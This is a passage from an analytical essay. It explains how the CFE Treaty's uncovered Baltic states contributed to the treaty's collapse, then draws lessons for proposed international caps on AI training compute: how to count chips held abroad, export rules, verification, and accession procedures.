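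- Several parties had acted against the treaty's aims, in particular by transferring weapons.

The ministry called Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's pending entry the "last straw". It pointed out that Finland borders the part of Russia inside the treaty area, and that other countries might station forces in Finland. Finland mattered more militarily than the Baltic states had in 2004, because it had a large army and its entry more than doubled the length of NATO's land border with Russia.

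Even so, Finland's membership can hardly explain the treaty's collapse. Russia had stopped observing the limits more than 15 years before Finland joined, and Finland applied because Russia had invaded Ukraine. The northern territory outside the treaty may have prompted Russia to withdraw formally, but the treaty had long since stopped working between Russia and NATO.

Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023. Its foreign ministry said that keeping the treaty even as a formality had become unacceptable, according to European Pravda's *Russia Completely Withdraws from Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023). The ministry also said that arms control agreements with NATO members were impossible "as of today" (TASS, 2023).

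The same day, NATO announced that its members in the treaty would suspend it. According to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023), this was because they could not accept complying while Russia did not. The United States, Britain and France were among those that suspended it in 2023. Germany, Poland, Turkey and most of the remaining allies followed in 2024, as did Moldova and Russia's ally Belarus. Kazakhstan and Ukraine suspended it in 2025, which left Armenia and Azerbaijan as the only parties that had not.

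### Cause, bargaining point or symptom

Russia's conduct in the negotiations is a more reliable guide to its priorities than its lists of grounds, because governments can add complaints to a list without giving anything up. The table compares what Russia demanded with what it did when the subject came up.

| Issue | Russia's demand | Russia's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic states outside the treaty | Accession by March 2008; later, terms settled in advance | Welcomed NATO's partial offer; did not press the point in June 2009 |
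| Flank limits on Russia | Abolition | Ruled out any deal without it; hinted at political promises as a substitute |
| Georgia and Moldova | Separation from the treaty | Let them into the package and offered some openness, but would not accept NATO's terms on withdrawal and consent |
| American forces in Bulgaria and Romania | Legal justification, and no new bases | Kept complaining, although both countries had treaty limits |
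| Missile defence in Central Europe | An end to the American plans | Denied a direct link in 2007; the dispute slowed the talks in 2011 |
| Ceilings of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia | Reduction by June 2008 | Quietly dropped the demand at the end of 2007 |

The gap does not appear to have been a main cause of the suspension. If it had been, progress on closing it should have made Russia more willing to return to the treaty. The Baltic states attended the Bad Saarow meeting, NATO offered early discussions on the terms of their accession, and by 2010 they were to be equal participants in the talks. None of this changed Russia's position on the flank limits or on Georgia. Russia also objected to American forces in Bulgaria and Romania, which were parties to the treaty, so Estonia's accession would probably not have ended Russian objections to allied forces there.

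Russia also seems to have used the gap only partly as a bargaining point. It raised the gap alongside larger demands, and Antonov used the gap's history to argue against the flank limits. But a government usually gives up a bargaining point in return for something. Eurasia Daily Monitor suggested that Russia would drop its complaint about Bulgaria and Romania if the West accepted Russian troops in Moldova and Georgia. The cables show no similar offer on the Baltic states, and Antonov was still asking for their terms in December 2008.

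Lachowski (2009), in *The CFE Treaty One Year After Its Suspension*, treats the whole crisis as a reflection of wider strategic and political disputes. He blames Russia for ignoring its political commitments, and the United States for losing interest in the treaty and using it as a pawn. The timing of Russia's main steps away from the treaty supports him. They followed quarrels over missile defence and American bases in 2007, the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. None followed a large NATO deployment to the Baltic states that the treaty would have prevented.

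The gap was therefore mostly a symptom of the wider dispute, though Russia's concern about it was genuine. The gap gave Russian leaders a simple and accurate example of how the treaty had become outdated, which made the suspension easier to defend. The flank limits and the refusal to ratify probably mattered more in 2007, and the war in Georgia did more than anything else to prevent a repair.

NATO never offered Russia binding Baltic ceilings in advance while keeping the flank limits, so nobody knows whether Russia would have accepted such a deal. Antonov's statements suggest that it would have refused. Records of Putin's instructions to his negotiators could settle the question, as could the Russian general staff's 2007 assessments of what NATO might send to the Baltic states. If the general staff considered a large deployment there likely and urgent, the gap would deserve more of the blame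 for bringing the treaty down.

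## What uncovered countries would mean for a cap on AI computing power

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that countries may use or hold for training advanced AI. The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be, and the specialised chips used for training are easier to count than software. No international cap exists, but researchers have drafted several proposals. Like the CFE Treaty, a cap would bind only the countries that joined it, and chips elsewhere might go uncounted. A cap could probably still work with many countries outside it if its members controlled the supply of chips and counted the ones their own companies used abroad.

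### What the proposals would limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an early version of the cap, which would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Researchers disagree widely about the right limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a level above which training would be illegal. Those levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

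The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full treaty text by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic for humanity. Their draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. They estimate that 10²⁴ operations would take two years on 16 H100s, 12 days on 1,000, and less than three hours on 100,000. A limit on training therefore depends on knowing where the large clusters are.

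### How they treat countries that stay out

MIRI's draft begins with the United States and China and leaves other countries to join later. It is much stricter about outsiders than the CFE Treaty, which let parties send tanks to them freely. Members would need approval from a technical body for every transfer of AI chips, and the body would normally refuse transfers to non-members. It would also normally refuse to let non-members have the machines that make the chips.

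Members could also act against a non-member directly. With credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. Helping to detect such work in non-member countries would be voluntary. Scher and colleagues consider enforcement against outsiders essential because they expect that if the US and China halted without it, the next closest developer would overtake them, probably within a couple of years.

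Koopmanschap and Barten found controls on chip exports in only three of the eight proposals: MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). However, three of the other five are studies of verification rather than complete agreements.

Remote use gets even less attention. Only MIRI's draft deals with non-members that rent chips in member countries, and it suggests a ban only as a possible extra, since inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. The reverse case, where a member's company uses chips in a non-member country, is closer to the Baltic problem. The draft requires each member to stop illegal training by anyone "within its jurisdiction", but none of its 20 definitions covers whether that includes a company's computing abroad. In a separate post on countries that stay out,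 MIRI points to duties not to assist banned research, which would apply to members' citizens and companies anywhere. Those duties would help, but a clear rule on training abroad would be better.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China sign an agreement while some countries with much weaker AI capabilities stay out. If one of these countries acquired enough chips to catch up, members could withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The CFE Treaty had a similar remedy for a build-up beyond its limits. Both remedies have the drawback that a member can respond to the gap only by leaving the agreement.

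*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, recommends a US–Chinese deal. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. It might also place new data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's sites without attacking its homeland. Third countries would make this agreement safer, but only because both sides would know what was there.

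*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development as a game between two countries. The model is useful for estimating how quickly each country must respond to cheating, but it doesn't include a third country where either could put its chips.

### Three ways to count the same chips

Suppose countries A and B each accept a cap of 100 units of computing power and already have 100 at home. A company from A then installs 40 more units in country C, which has not joined, and its engineers in A use them over the network. The two members can now use 240 units instead of 200. A has broken the cap only if the agreement counts the units in C toward A's total.

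The table shows A's total under each method, for this case and four variations. A total of 140 means that the method counts the extra units.

| The 40 units in country C | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's company owns and uses them | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| A's company owns them but leaves them idle | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| A's company owns them and rents them to customers in C | 100 | 140 | 100 |
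| A company from C owns them and rents them to A's company | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| A company from C owns and uses them | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Counting chips by location misses all five cases. The CFE Treaty counted weapons this way, so a German tank stopped counting when it crossed into Lithuania. Inspectors can check the count by visiting buildings, but the rule gives companies a reason to move their chips across a border.

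Counting by owner removes that reward. In October 1991, the CFE parties counted the Soviet weapons still in the Baltic states this way. For chips, the weak point is leasing, because A's company could sell the 40 units to a firm in C, rent them back and use them as before.

Counting by user would include the leased chips but miss the idle ones, which A's company could start using the day after an inspection. It also requires records of who is running what, and in country C only the operator has them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the tools that governments cannot yet rely on. Until governments can rely on them, a customer could hide behind an intermediary.

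The best rule would probably combine the three. Chips in a member country would count by location, and chips elsewhere would count against a member if its companies owned or used them. This would cover every case in the table except the last, in which C acts for itself. No method of counting can cover that case, because C has accepted no cap. The members could only keep C from getting the chips or pressure it afterwards.

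Enforcing the rule would be harder than writing it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim jurisdiction over the same site. A country's actual control also depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the government can enforce its orders. If C ordered the operator not to hand over its records, A might be unable to prove what its own company was doing there.

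### The American diffusion rule

The United States briefly had a scheme that counted chips by both country and company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on 13 January 2025 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal. Most other countries had a quota.

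ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the quota as 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country for 2025 to 2027. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the quota allowed each country roughly 50,000 of them. Officials also had to consider where a buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore have faced the same presumption of refusal as a buyer in China.

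Large cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a special status. Under it, they could put up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country in the middle group, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* adds that they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and other trusted countries, and that chips exported under this status did not count towards the host country's quota. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could thus have installed 70,000 in a country whose own quota was 50,000.

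In the example, the company from A would have failed this test. Even if it owned all 140 units, the 7 per cent limit would have allowed it fewer than 10 in country C.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it, so there is no record of how well it worked. It was an export control rather than a treaty, and it put no cap on the United States. But it shows that a government can limit chips by place and by company in one regulation. The United States did not need the consent of the countries it limited, because American law applied to the sellers. NATO and Russia could not have limited tanks in the Baltic states this way, because the Baltic states' allies had tanks of their own to send.

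### A test for when a gap is tolerable

Leaving some countries uncovered is tolerable as long as the computing power there, plus what could be added before others detect the increase and respond, stays below the amount that would defeat the cap. This test is only an illustration and does not come from any treaty or proposal.

The table applies it to tanks in the Baltic states, using the figures from around 2002, and to the 40 units in country C.

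| | Baltic states | Country C |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered stock | 3 tanks | 40 units |
| Possible addition before a response | 459 tanks | 40 units |
| Total | 462 tanks | 80 units |
| Amount that would defeat the limit | 1,131 tanks | 100 units |
| Result | Tolerable | Tolerable, but only just |

The Baltic column assumes that NATO could have sent a brigade with 153 tanks to each of the three countries before Russia reacted. This favors the Russian argument, since NATO later took about a year to send much smaller units. The column also assumes that a surprise attack would have required at least as many tanks as Russia kept in the Leningrad Military District and Kaliningrad. The gap passes easily on these numbers.

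It fails under the threshold of 41 tanks in Russia's 2009 draft treaty, while NATO's 1997 promise on stationing forces included no number. The two sides were disagreeing about the threshold, and the members of a compute cap would be wise to agree on theirs in advance.

The assumptions for country C are that A's company could add 10 units a month, that B would need four months to notice and respond, and that 100 extra units would defeat the cap by giving A twice its allowance. If B needed seven months, the total, including the chips already in C, would reach 110 and the gap would no longer be tolerable. B's response time therefore matters almost as much as the number of chips already in C.

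The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink. In Gan's main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than six after two years, because both countries would have kept adding chips without training better models. Gan estimates that the agreement would stop being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. These numbers come from a scenario, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would also apply if the extra chips were in a third country.

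Better software would make the test harder to pass each year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falling by two-thirds a year. At that rate, if 100 units would defeat the cap today, 76 would be enough in three months, and the gap's total of 80 would fail the test. After about ten months, the 40 units already in C would be enough alone. A and B would also have to lower their own caps. This is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient training. The CFE negotiators had no comparable problem, because the number of tanks needed for an invasion did not fall that fast.

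The members might not know how large the uncovered stock was. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, there are about 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which perhaps a million have no traceable owner. Satellites can reliably find sites with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but a site with 100 fits in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

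*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with suppliers' records, public information and inspections. Inspectors would have no right to enter country C, so the members would have to rely on the other three. They would also need to decide what to do if they found a site. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this question out of their analysis, and until it is answered, nobody can say how long a response would take.

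### How far the comparison holds

The most obvious difference between tanks and chips is that location matters less for chips. Tanks threaten the countries they can reach, which is why Russia cared about Estonia and hardly mentioned Slovenia, although neither was in the treaty. A data centre in Slovenia would be as useful to a distant company as one in Estonia, and the owner of a model trained there could copy it anywhere within hours. For a compute cap, the important questions about an uncovered country are who owns and uses its chips, where it can get more, and who its allies are.

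Alliances affect the response as much as the threat does. If country C were a military ally of A, B could not bomb a data centre there without risking war with A. Sanctions would be safer but slower. The threat of force MIRI proposes would therefore be most credible against isolated countries, and much less credible against those protected by a nuclear power. The Baltic states had such protection after 2004, when Russia could complain about allied deployments but could hardly prevent them.

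Uncovered countries could be a bigger problem for a cap on AI computing power than they were for the CFE Treaty. A few hundred tanks in Latvia would have changed the regional balance, but NATO would have needed many more to invade Russia. With AI, one large site might be enough to defeat a cap. MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo every member's restraint. Anyone who accepts its view of superintelligence must tolerate very little computing power outside the cap. Those who worry mainly about one country gaining a lead over another can tolerate more, because a small uncovered site would not change who is ahead.

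Even in MIRI's view, a single breach of the limit would not necessarily be a disaster. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. A non-member that slightly exceeded the limit would at first repeat earlier work. The danger would come from much larger runs or much better methods.

The concentration of the chip supply is the strongest reason to think a cap could survive with some countries outside it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, dominate the market for the necessary memory. If these companies' home governments joined the cap, very few countries outside it could build a large modern data centre without their help. Unlike tanks, which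 can stay in service for decades, AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a non-member would need replacements to keep its stock useful.

This argument depends on which countries stay out. China has a growing chip industry, so export controls could not close the gap left by a cap that excluded it. Including Taiwan would be difficult because China would object to its joining as a state. Smuggling is also a problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, despite American controls. Far fewer smuggled chips could supply a dangerous site in an uncovered country.

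On balance, the Baltic case is a poor guide to which uncovered countries would be dangerous. A cap could probably ignore dozens of countries with few chips and no way to make them, wherever they were, but it could not ignore a country with a large stock of chips, the ability to make its own, or a member willing to supply it. The case is more useful as a warning about procedure, because the treaty's parties could not agree on how to close the gap once it had become a political dispute.

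### Accession rules that would carry over

The most useful rule would let other countries join from the start, which the CFE Treaty did not. MIRI wants other countries to join its agreement, but none of the draft's 15 articles is about accession. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes each article, including those on amendment and withdrawal, but mentions no procedure for admitting a new member. Adding one would be easy before signature and, as the CFE parties discovered, very hard later.

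Accession could also be simpler than it would have been for Estonia, which would have had to negotiate its own ceilings with 30 governments. MIRI's limit on training is the same for everyone, so a new member could accept it as it stands. If the cap instead gave each country an allowance, like the 100 units in the example, a new member would have to negotiate its own. A country with no chips would want an allowance above zero, but the existing members would not want to give it 100.

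MIRI's proposal also gives countries a better reason to join than the CFE Treaty gave the Baltic states. Members could buy chips and use shared computing, while non-members could expect neither. The Baltic states gave up little by staying out of the CFE Treaty, since NATO would defend them anyway.

Applying a treaty provisionally, before every government has ratified it, would be more valuable for AI chips than it was for tanks. The number of tanks in Europe did not double while the adapted CFE Treaty awaited ratification, but the number of AI chips might double during a similar delay. MIRI's draft gives members 120 days after entry into force to declare and consolidate their clusters, and has no article on the period before entry into force. Members could agree to freeze and declare their large sites on the day they sign.

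The same method could work for applicants, as long as a country had to declare its chips and admit inspectors first, and could buy more chips only after the members had approved it. Otherwise it might apply, stock up and leave. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would require a departing member to give up or disable its large clusters during a 12-month notice period, but a government that had decided to leave might not cooperate.

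The consensus rule, which would have let any CFE party veto a new member, calls for the most caution. MIRI's draft gives control to a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only when both agree. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It*, had a council of 15 that decided most matters by majority vote. Smaller countries would probably prefer majority rule, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting limits on its most important technology that other governments could change against its will.

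Accession could have a different rule from other decisions. A country that accepts the limits and admits inspectors makes the other members safer, so there is little reason to let any one of them block its accession. Dunay made much the same point about the Baltic states. Members could reasonably fear that a new member will use its status to acquire chips or the means to make them. MIRI's draft already requires the council's consensus for any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members. The members could keep that veto and give up their veto over accession. China could then block the sale of a lithography machine to a new member it distrusted, but could not keep that country's existing data centres outside the cap.
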